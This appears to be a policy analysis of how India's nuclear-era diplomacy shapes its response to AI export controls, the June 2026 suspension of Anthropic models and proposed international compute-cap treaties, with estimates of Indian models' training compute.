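Of India's nuclear-era complaints, the one about new divides between countries has most obviously carried over to AI, but its content has changed. Trivedi's main demand in the 1960s was for equal duties, while India's main demand in AI diplomacy has been for access to computing power, data and models. The nearest nuclear parallel is Article IV of the NPT, on sharing civilian technology, which was never India's chief grievance. The Indian Express article goes further and recommends that India join any open framework while "conditioning oversight on equitable access to compute and models". That is one adviser's opinion, not government policy, but it resembles the bargain India struck over nuclear trade in 2008.

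India has only partly returned to its earlier preference for the UN. It supports the UN in setting general principles for AI and discussing how to share the benefits. It prefers to address autonomous weapons in a smaller body that needs its consent rather than in the General Assembly, where a majority could act against its wishes. On supply chains, it has worked entirely outside the UN. India seems to choose forums for the influence they give it, and to care less about universal membership than its speeches in the 1960s suggested.

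Trivedi's and Ghose's demand that the leading states restrain themselves is largely missing from India's AI diplomacy. None of the AI declarations India has signed would make American or Chinese developers stop training more capable models. Such a demand would suit a country behind the frontier, as it suited India in the 1960s. But India also wants to buy and build on those models, whereas it had no comparable use for other countries' nuclear weapons.

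No AI text put to India has divided countries by a past date or reserved frontier development for a named few, so India has had no occasion to repeat its complaint about a permanent upper class of states. The September Call would avoid most of India's traditional objections. Its safety requests cover companies wherever they are based, the proposed institution would come from UN member states, and the leaders insisted on oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". India's nuclear-era arguments, applied consistently, would have given it more reason to sign the Call than to stay away. But the text leaves open who would set the capability thresholds and who would verify compliance, the questions India fought hardest over in the nuclear talks.

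## How did India respond when the United States restricted AI chips and models?

The AI declarations India signed required little of it, but two American export controls threatened its access to AI technology. In January 2025 the United States capped India's purchases of advanced AI chips, and in June 2026 it cut off all foreigners from two leading AI models. Neither case involved a treaty that India could sign or refuse, so its response shows how it reacts when another country imposes unequal access. That is weaker evidence of what India would accept in a negotiated agreement.

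### How the diffusion rule sorted countries

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 15 January, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May.

The rule required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Companies from 18 favoured destinations, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and Ireland, could generally buy the chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. Strict existing controls stayed in place for Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, among them China, Russia and Iran, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The rule capped purchases by all the remaining countries, including India. MP-IDSA's *Computational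 Resource Control* points out that this group also included Singapore and Yemen.

India had done better under the earlier chip controls, which covered countries of concern and exempted Country Group A:5, which had included India since 2018. The diffusion rule used a new list instead, so for these chips India lost a privilege that its membership in export control regimes had helped it earn.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said it chose the 18 countries because their governments had taken steps to stop advanced technology from being diverted and their firms were likely to use AI in ways that served the shared security interests of the United States and its allies. It set out no procedure for other governments to apply, so in that respect the list was a tier based on status, although the United States could have added India at any time, which the NPT's cut-off date for nuclear-weapon states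 does not allow.

### How many chips India could have bought

The rule measured chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), a score for computing power. *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, puts the 2025 limit for one approved company at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That implies about 15,825 TPP per chip, the rate used for the approximate figures in the last column.

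| Route | Limit in TPP | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per customer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, for all of India, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if India's government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Each company approved as a "validated end user" in India | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

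Press reports mixed up these limits. Hsiao (2025), for example, reported that India could buy the equivalent of 320,000 chips, but that limit applied to each approved company, and India could have had several. American cloud companies could also build data centres in India, but those approved to build worldwide could put no more than 7 per cent of their computing power in any one country outside the favoured group.

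The Bureau designed its limits for validated companies to stay about twelve months, or one generation, behind what the most advanced models would need. An Indian company could therefore have expanded quickly and still been unable to train a frontier model on chips in India. This restriction resembles the NPT's division of states more closely than anything in the AI declarations does.

The rule also restricted model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. Exporting the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have required a licence unless the weights were published, and the Bureau would normally have refused one for destinations like India. This also applied to models trained abroad on American chips, so an Indian developer that used those chips to train a model above the threshold would have needed American permission to send its own weights to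 another country. The rule put no new limits on using American models over the internet.

### The Indian reaction and the withdrawal

On 16 January, unnamed Indian officials said that the commerce and technology ministries were "evaluating the impact", according to Rediff's *India Assesses Impact of US AI Chip Export Restrictions* (2025). Ashok Chandak, who headed the semiconductor industry's association, expected little effect in the short term but worried that uncertainty over licences could delay large projects. Das Gupta asked the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, whether India planned to design its own graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip used for AI. Vaishnaw said that the government was consulting industry about it. At Davos later that month, he estimated that India would need three to five years, according to Storyboard18 (2025).

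The officials quoted that month did not call the rule discriminatory, the word India had used for the NPT. They may have complained in private, but they had good reasons to wait. India's public programme was then aiming for about 10,000 GPUs, well below the cap. The incoming Trump administration had 120 days to change the rule before companies had to comply. India could also hope for better terms, and Business Standard's *GPU Restrictions* (2025) suggested that India's ties with the United States might win it "favoured status".

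By April the rule looked more damaging. The Carnegie Endowment found that most Indian observers expected it to hold back American companies' data centres in India, which both governments were trying to encourage. A semiconductor executive told Carnegie that India would reach the cap with roughly 17,000 next-generation GPUs.

In May the Bureau told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). It said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted in Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*. Indian officials had not made this complaint about status in public, and there is no sign that India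 in particular brought about the withdrawal. Because the rule was withdrawn, India did not have to decide whether to give security assurances in return for a higher cap. That decision would have been a much better test of its attitude to tiered access.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the American developer Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Indian Express (2026) reported that Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for everyone.

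The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to selected organisations because it could find and exploit software flaws. Fable 5 was a version with safeguards for general sale. Anthropic argued that one narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

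The US restrictions on Anthropic's models came only weeks after the company had included India in Project Glasswing, a programme that used Mythos models for cyber defence. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT services company, had just announced a partnership with Anthropic that included 50,000 licences for its staff. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) quotes the head of a cybersecurity company who said Indian firms would have to go back to reviewing code by hand. Another executive thought losing Fable 5 hardly mattered but losing Mythos 5 was a setback.

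A senior Indian official told Das and Aryan that India would also raise the matter through diplomatic channels. The official said the interruption might temporarily disrupt Indian businesses, but that the lasting damage would be to the AI companies' revenues. This was a reasonable point about India's leverage, since India was Anthropic's second-largest market after the United States, accounting for 5.8 per cent of the use of its Claude chatbot.

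The United States lifted the order after an interruption that Mint describes as lasting days. Nothing links the lifting to Indian diplomacy. Mint notes that the order made no distinction between a bank in Mumbai and a university in Berlin. The order did divide people by nationality, but it put Indians in the same position as Germans and Chinese, so it did not create a separate tier for India.

### Did the restrictions drive India's own AI programme?

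After the June order, many Indian business leaders called for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing that foreigners could not switch off. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, urged Indian organisations to use smaller open-source models, including Chinese ones. The investor Mohandas Pai wanted the government to set up a fund of 500 billion rupees a year for AI and other advanced technology.

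The government had already approved a programme, the IndiaAI Mission, in March 2024, with a five-year budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion). The budget included 19.7 billion rupees for an innovation centre and only 0.2 billion for "Safe & Trusted AI", according to a written answer in parliament's upper house (Rajya Sabha, 2024).

The mission was already seeking more computing power before the United States issued the diffusion rule. The government invited bids to supply it in August 2024 and closed the bidding in November. On 31 January 2025, less than three weeks after the rule, Vaishnaw announced that more than 18,000 GPUs would be available and invited proposals for Indian foundation models, according to Digital India's *UnionMinister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). The American restrictions may have added urgency to the existing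 programme, particularly to the plan for an Indian GPU.

India also kept expanding its public supply of GPUs after the restrictions ended. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India* (2025) argued that Indian companies could now buy all the chips they needed, so the government should reconsider its own purchases. But the government had more than 38,000 GPUs available by December 2025, according to the Lokmat Times (2025), and announced another 20,000 in February 2026. By the time of the June order, it was already planning a much larger budget for the mission's second phase.

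The programme has not made India independent. Its shared computing facility runs on Nvidia chips, so a new American export control could slow its growth. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, describes a planned supercomputer in India that would use Emirati money and American chips. Indian rules would require its data to stay in the country. She calls this kind of arrangement "managed interdependence". India would control how the machine is used but still rely on foreign suppliers to build it.

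Money is another limit. Hemant Mohapatra, whose firm has invested in both Anthropic and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, estimated in The Indian Express that training a trillion-parameter model from scratch could cost $500–600 million in total. That is 40–48 per cent of the mission's original five-year budget. He thought talent and GPU access were more immediate obstacles than money.

### Joining Pax Silica

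While building up computing power at home, India also moved closer to the United States, its main supplier. Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, held its first summit in Washington in December 2025. *India Joins Pax Silica*, published by India's World, does not list India among the founding signatories, but India signed the group's declaration on 20 February 2026, during the New Delhi AI summit. It also signed a joint statement with the United States called the "India-U.S. AI Opportunity Partnership", according to PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026).

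The group's stated aims are to reduce "coercive dependencies", protect the technology that AI relies on and help members deploy it on a large scale. Accounts of the signing mention no inspections, limits on Indian models or guaranteed supply of chips, so India seems to have few specific duties or rights under the agreement.

Joining Pax Silica still had diplomatic value. Fortune (2026) linked it to warming relations after a dispute over India's purchases of Russian oil. At the signing ceremony, the American side declared, "we say no to weaponised dependency", according to Odisha Bytes' *India Signs Pax Silica Declaration, Joins US-Led Tech And Critical Minerals Initiative* (2026). Less than four months later, an Indian cybersecurity executive called the suspension of Anthropic's models "weaponisation of technology".

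### Is this the nuclear story again?

A director at the Observer Research Foundation, a New Delhi think tank, called the suspension "déjà vu" in the Deccan Herald. The director recalled that India was denied technology after its 1974 nuclear test and argued that each denial had pushed the country to develop its own. The director acknowledged that India was not the explicit target in 2026, and dated the diffusion rule to May 2025, when the United States actually withdrew it.

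| | Nuclear trade after 1974 | Diffusion rule | June 2026 suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | India's own test | Fear that advanced AI would reach rivals | A reported jailbreak |
| Duration | Decades | About four months, mostly before companies had to comply | Days |
| Way to regain access | Safeguards on all nuclear facilities | Security assurances, or approval of individual companies | None offered to India |
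| How it ended | An exception for India alone, in 2008 | Withdrawal for all countries | Lifted for all users |

The comparison between the nuclear and AI restrictions is most useful as a warning about dependence, because in each case a foreign government could stop supplies that India had come to rely on. The nuclear restrictions lasted long enough to force India to develop alternatives, but the AI restrictions ended before it had to. India was already spending on AI for other reasons.

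India has not reached the final stage, a negotiated exception, with AI. It got its nuclear exception after it had built weapons it would not give up and the United States had come to want it as a partner. In AI, India has the partnership and a large market, but no frontier model of its own to bargain with. Partnership has not secured special treatment so far either. Japan and Britain joined Pax Silica before India did, and their citizens lost access to Anthropic's models on the same day as India's.

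## Which designs for an AI agreement would India be likely to accept?

No government has yet asked India to join a binding AI agreement that treats some countries or developers differently from others, but researchers have drafted several. Six features of the nuclear agreements help to predict how India would respond: how the agreement divides states, what it demands of the leading states, whether India can move into a higher group, whether India has a vote, what access India gains, and whether the agreement affects India's defences.

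Most of the drafts would control AI by limiting training compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found limits ranging from 10²¹ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. How any such limit would affect India depends on how much compute Indian developers use.

### How much compute have India's largest models used?

The Indian company Sarvam AI launched Sarvam-105B, apparently the largest Indian model with published training figures, at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. It is a "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its parameters to process each token. An estimate of its training compute should therefore count only these "active" parameters. The model card, Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, gives 10.3 billion of them, and Sarvam AI reports elsewhere that it trained the model on 12 trillion tokens:

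6 × (10.3 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper about a Tamil language model, lists the company's smaller model, Sarvam 30B, as having 2.4 billion active parameters. With 16 trillion training tokens, its training compute comes to about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Param2, from the Indian developer BharatGen, has the same number of active parameters and would have needed more than 50 trillion tokens to match Sarvam-105B's training compute. These estimates leave out later fine-tuning, which would raise them somewhat.

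Proposed limits vary widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. *India's AI Gambit*, an essay by Waslekar, the Indian head of the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, suggests a cap 10,000 times higher.

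| Limit (FLOP) | What would apply above it | Sarvam-105B's compute relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Regulation, under the lowest limit that Scholefield and colleagues found | 740 times the limit |
| 10²² | Approval by American and Chinese inspectors (Scher and colleagues) | 74 times the limit |
| 10²⁴ | A ban (Scher and colleagues) | 74 per cent |
| 10²⁵ | Extra duties under the EU's AI Act | 7 per cent |
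| 10²⁶ | Reporting, under President Biden's former executive order | 0.7 per cent |
| 10²⁸ | A ban (Waslekar) | 0.007 per cent |

India's next large model would probably exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. Financial Express' *Sarvam plans trillion-parameter AI model in 6 months* reports that the company intends to train a model with more than a trillion parameters on 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Trained on the same 12 trillion tokens, it would stay under the limit only if it used less than 1.4 per cent of its parameters at a time. Sarvam-105B uses about 10 per cent, and at that rate the new model would need about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

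If each chip in the planned cluster were only as fast as an H100, Nvidia's older model, and ran at 40 per cent of its top speed, the cluster would reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁶ in about ten months. Reaching 10²⁸ would take 80 years, and even with the faster Blackwell chips it would take decades.

The leading developers would reach 10²⁸ FLOP much sooner. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 27 times that of Sarvam-105B. It says the largest training runs could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Steady growth between those points would take the leaders past 10²⁸ in about 2028. A cap at that level would therefore stop American companies first and Chinese ones soon after, while Indian companies still had plenty of room to grow.

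A cap of 10²⁴ would have the opposite effect, although it would apply to every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had already passed that level by mid-2025. Under their draft, the owners could keep running these models but train them only a little further. India would have no model of its own above the cap unless it finished the trillion-parameter one in time. The agreement's start date would then work much like the NPT's 1967 cut-off. India would also have a reason to hurry, as it apparently did before the nuclear test ban. The parallel is imperfect because Indians could still use the older models that are free to download.

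Even a cap that suited India at first could become a problem if it fell over time. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods have been cutting the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. Holding ability constant would therefore require repeatedly lowering the cap. Lowering it from 10²⁴ to a third of that would leave India unable to repeat the training run for Sarvam-105B. The MIRI draft also restricts AI research, partly to reduce the need for such cuts.

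### Chips in return for inspection

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", which he describes as an NPT for AI. It would work in four steps:

1. Governments regulate their own frontier developers, for example by requiring risk assessments before large training runs and reports on large data centres.
2. An International AI Agency develops common safeguards and monitors whether each country complies.
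3. The countries that make the most advanced AI chips sell large quantities only to states that the agency has found compliant.
4. A state that has lost access, or never had it, can gain it by complying.

This is an access condition, more like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's demand for safeguards than the NPT's division of states. Eligibility does not depend on a past date, and American developers would follow the same safeguards as Indian ones. Belfield concedes that critics might still see an unfair divide between states allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not. He says large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might object, and India would have similar reasons to do so.

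India would probably join the agency after hard bargaining over which data centres inspectors could enter. It would want to exempt military ones, as it did with military reactors in 2006. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies and exclude China, so China could not obstruct India's admission as it has in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India is not a formal American ally, but its membership of Pax Silica suggests that Washington would have little reason to exclude it.

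India might object to two parts of the plan. Belfield suggests building chips that slow down or stop without continuing approval from another party. After the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026, Indian officials would be wary of giving foreigners another way to shut off AI systems India uses. He also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models jointly. If India had to accept inspections to buy chips while a group it could not join trained the best models, the arrangement would look much more like the NPT.

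The main reason this estimate could be wrong is that India can already buy chips without such conditions. In 2008 it accepted inspections to enter a nuclear market that had been closed to it for decades. With chips, it would be accepting inspections to keep access it already has, and it might well refuse unless the United States first credibly threatened to cut off supplies. Washington gave India some reason to doubt such threats when it withdrew the diffusion rule in 2025.

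### Caps agreed first by the United States and China

The MIRI draft aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Countries could freely train models using less than 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to open its code and data to the agreement's technical staff, and inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing. The draft would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors.

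India's old argument for equal duties would give it little reason to reject the MIRI draft. Like Trivedi's plan for a universal halt in nuclear production, the draft would let the leading countries keep what they have but stop everyone from going further. It would stop large American and Chinese training runs from the day it took effect, whereas the NPT required the nuclear powers only to negotiate in good faith.

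The inequality is in who would run the agreement. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern it by consensus, and either country could veto the technical staff's decisions. The council could also amend the agreement for everyone if its members agreed. Scher and colleagues say the council could add members, and they expect these to include states with significant power or leverage over AI development. India could ask for a seat but would not be entitled to one.

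The worst consequence for India would be China's power over the Indian AI industry. A Chinese inspector could refuse permission for another model like Sarvam-105B, while India would have no say over Chinese models. The council would have to approve sales of equipment for making AI chips by consensus, even when the buyer was a party to the agreement, so China could also stop India from building an AI chip factory. Challenge inspections would need consensus too. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, which no state can do alone under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

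India would almost certainly refuse the draft as written because India would have no vote, China could block its progress, and the rules would reach military data centres, though with some allowance for secrecy. A permanent seat on the council would remove much of India's objection.

India's dependence on foreign chips is the strongest reason to doubt this prediction. States outside the agreement could not buy AI chips from its members. After 1974 India kept its nuclear programme going with its own uranium and engineers, but it cannot make advanced AI chips. If the United States and China both refused to sell, India would struggle to find another supplier. Belfield points out that stockpiling would not help for long because new generations quickly make old chips uncompetitive. The draft also allows sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military force against a dangerous AI project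 in any country. India might sign under this pressure. Leaving would then be hard, because a withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a broader founding group, in which NATO members and China agree on a compute cap and then press other countries to sign. He recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for raising the cap. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

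India might like the time limit if countries that joined later had a say in what followed. It had no say when the NPT's parties made that treaty permanent. India would be less receptive to Finke's reason for the short notice period. He wants members to be able to leave quickly enough to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips to match the leaders. India could be that country, and its catching up would then count as the emergency that justifies leaving.

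If the United States and China agreed on such a cap without India, India would most likely follow it without signing. In the example Finke uses to set the notice period, the limit is near the scale of today's frontier training runs, well above anything India has trained. India could announce that it would voluntarily stay below the limit, just as it voluntarily refrains from nuclear testing. But it might sign early to gain a vote on when the cap should rise, especially if the United States wanted India's support as much as it did in 2005.

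The United States and China are far from agreeing on a cap. At their September 2026 summit, they agreed to a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. India would probably accept an invitation to join the channel, which would give it useful information and require little in return.

### One threshold for every developer

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty. Any model above a compute threshold would need audits of its abilities and of its developer's security and management. Government AI safety institutes would set the threshold and revise it as methods improved. If they judged a model's risk unacceptable, member states would have to make sure its development paused. The treaty would need the United States and China as parties to be effective, but the same rule would apply to a developer in any country.

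India would probably sign a treaty like this if it covered only civilian AI and let India's safety institute help set the threshold. The most intrusive tests require access to a model's inner workings, and the review suggests that each institute may be able to run such tests only on models from its own country. In that case, Indian officials would examine Indian models, and other countries would accept their results. India would find this easier to accept than foreign inspectors, but the other institutes would have to trust India's.

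India may not have a say in setting the threshold. Belfield's 2024 list of countries in the international network of safety institutes does not include India. If that network alone chose the threshold, India would again be following rules that others had written. The treaty would cover most serious Indian models if the threshold were 10²¹ FLOP, but none of those with published figures if it were 10²⁵.

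Covering military AI could also keep India out of an agreement. Scholefield and colleagues would prefer their treaty to cover military models as well as civilian ones. India voted against a UN resolution that only asked for a report on autonomous weapons, so it would probably reject a treaty that let other governments pause its military projects. Negotiators could exempt military projects, but China and the United States would each suspect the other of moving its most dangerous work to military laboratories.

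Waslekar calls his proposal an "inverse" NPT because it would restrict the few companies at the frontier and leave everyone else unrestricted. He wants India to rally developing countries behind an agreement that would cap training at 10²⁸ FLOP for ten years, with reviews every five. Its members would also share an international research laboratory, and India, Brazil and South Africa would host centres to train AI specialists.

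In a 2025 essay, he wrote that the cap was 100,000 times what Indian models then used. It is about 13,500 times what Sarvam-105B used, so the gap has narrowed, but the cap would still leave Indian developers plenty of room.

His second cap, 10²¹ FLOP for running models rather than training them, is harder to judge because he does not say what period it covers. If it means operations per second, it would allow about a million H100s working at full speed. If it means the total for one model, Sarvam-105B would reach it after producing about 49 billion tokens, at the usual estimate of two operations per active parameter per token. A popular model could pass that quickly, so on this reading the agreement would restrict India almost at once.

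India would have strong reasons to sign the training cap if the United States and China did. It would be less likely to lead the campaign that Waslekar wants, because the cap would mainly restrict American companies, and India buys its chips and many of its AI services from the United States. It has not signed even the September Call, whose demands were much smaller. But another sudden loss of access to American models could make an Indian government more willing to annoy Washington.

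| Design | How India could gain the leaders' rights | New limits on the leaders | India's say in the rules | What India would gain | India's likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | By meeting the safeguards | Same safeguards as others | Depends on its place in the agency | Continued access to advanced chips | Join, after bargaining over inspections |
| MIRI draft | Only if the council admits it | Large training runs stop | None at first | Chips, which outsiders cannot buy | Refuse without a council seat |
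| Cap agreed first by NATO states and China | By signing later | Training capped | None over the original terms | Little beyond relief from pressure | Follow the cap without signing |
| Conditional treaty | Same rule from the start | Audits and possible pauses | Through its safety institute, if admitted | Oversight of foreign models | Sign if military AI is left out |
| "Inverse" NPT | Same cap from the start | Capped years before India | Large, as a founder | Shared research and a training centre | Sign if the US and China do |

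### The Indian debate on rules made by two powers

Ashok Kantha, a former Indian ambassador to China, discusses the September summit in *In great powers’ AI race, New Delhi’s place will depend on capabilities* (The Indian Express). He warns of a "G2 overlay", in which the two countries with most of the world's frontier compute shape the rules for everyone. He argues that in the nuclear order, measures the leading powers took to reduce risks between themselves became a basis for discriminatory controls on others.

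The history partly supports him, since the two superpowers drafted the NPT together. But they also negotiated the 1963 partial test ban with Britain, and India readily joined that treaty, which still allowed it to test underground. Whether India has objected to agreements between great powers has depended heavily on the terms.

Kantha does not want India to oppose talks between Washington and Beijing. He recommends welcoming any step that reduces risk, insisting that many countries take part in setting norms for frontier AI, and asking to join the arrangements for reporting incidents. He also wants India to build its own chips, models and ability to test frontier systems, because he thinks capability will earn it more influence than declarations will. He expects India to stay out of China's proposed AI organisation.

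*Ahimsa against extinction* (Kumar, 2026) shares the worry about two-power control but puts more emphasis on regulation. Kumar, a former defence secretary who now chairs the commission that recruits India's civil servants, writes that the United States and China "cannot write the rules for everyone". He suggests that India consider setting domestic capability thresholds, with stricter testing and oversight as systems become more autonomous. He bases this on the safety rules for nuclear material and the graded precautions that laboratories take with dangerous germs. He also wants India to use its influence among developing countries to build support for common safeguards.

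Kumar's plan would help India in a negotiation. If India already tested its own advanced models, it could cite its testing system as evidence that it deserved chips or a role in making the rules, much as it used its export controls to join the MTCR. But Kumar is writing in a personal capacity, and the government has so far spent little on AI safety. Waslekar complains that Indian policymakers have largely avoided debating AI that surpasses humans, preferring to focus on productivity and social welfare.

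That matters most for the stricter designs. Finke assumes that governments would agree to a cap only if they feared AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. An Indian government that thinks of AI mainly as a tool for development would see a cap as a large sacrifice for a doubtful benefit. Kantha, Kumar and Waslekar all want India to have more influence over the rules, but only Kumar and Waslekar ask it to support new limits on frontier AI.

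### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

India is more likely to accept a high cap because it has no frontier model and cannot soon build one, so the cap would mostly restrict those leading in AI. But India had no bomb in 1968 either, and it still refused to promise never to build one. Its decision on a cap would depend on whether Indian leaders come to see frontier AI as a military necessity. Sarvam AI's planned trillion-parameter model will specialise in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific reasoning, according to Financial Express, and the armed forces could use all of these. India will probably find a cap harder to accept as its own models improve.

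India is also somewhat more likely to accept an agreement because private companies lead AI development. An agreement would mostly regulate businesses, many of them foreign, and would give India some oversight of American companies whose products it already uses. India has accepted inspections of private industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But Indian developers might lobby against inspections for fear of losing trade secrets. Belfield writes that American drug companies had the same fear in the 1990s when they campaigned against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons.

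The ease of copying models affects the designs differently. It makes training caps easier to accept, because India could keep using powerful models that others had released. The Indian Express article notes that developers have made more than 150,000 versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The MIRI draft would let Indian companies adapt such models to some extent. For example, a company could train a model with 24 billion parameters on about 70 billion more tokens before needing permission from the American and Chinese inspectors.

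India is less likely to accept inspections in return for chips if it can download good models from abroad. It would then have less need of chips to train its own, although it would still need chips to run them. Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam AI's chief executive, warns against relying on free foreign models because Chinese developers might soon stop releasing them. If they did, India would need chips more and would be more willing to accept inspections to get them.

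India is more likely to accept an agreement while it depends on foreign chips. India made its own plutonium, but Business Standard's *Why Sarvam's new 105B model marks a shift in India's sovereign AI* (2026) reports that it trained Sarvam-105B on Nvidia hardware. A supplier can therefore press India harder over AI than it could over nuclear weapons. That pressure also gives India a reason to develop its own chips or buy Chinese ones, and either would reduce the supplier's leverage.

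Some scholars reject the nuclear comparison. *Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper for a British academic conference, calls it "fundamentally wrong" to rely on the NPT as a model for governing AI. It argues that AI development is too decentralised for a few states to control, that developing countries speak up more than they did in the 1960s, and that the nuclear powers never kept their promise to disarm.

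The argument about decentralisation is weak for today's frontier models. The paper says developers can do advanced training on chips almost a decade old, but the largest training runs need thousands of recent chips. Belfield notes that many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the NSG's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Decentralisation matters more for models some way behind the frontier. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, it falls 27-fold in three years. On that trend, the compute Sarvam AI used for its 2026 model could have produced a model about as capable as the 2023 version of GPT-4. A cap or a ban on chip sales might therefore delay India by several years without stopping it, which would make India less willing to make large concessions to join.

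The paper's point about developing countries has a similar effect. India attacked the NPT in the 1960s, but most developing countries eventually joined it. If more of them now demand a share of the technology, India will have allies in holding out for better terms. African countries also supply minerals that chipmakers need, which gives them some leverage.

The most relevant lesson for drafting an AI agreement comes from the nuclear powers' broken promise to disarm, which India never put much faith in. India would probably be at least as skeptical of a promise that American and Chinese developers would accept limits later. It would find it much harder to dismiss an agreement that bound those developers from the first day.
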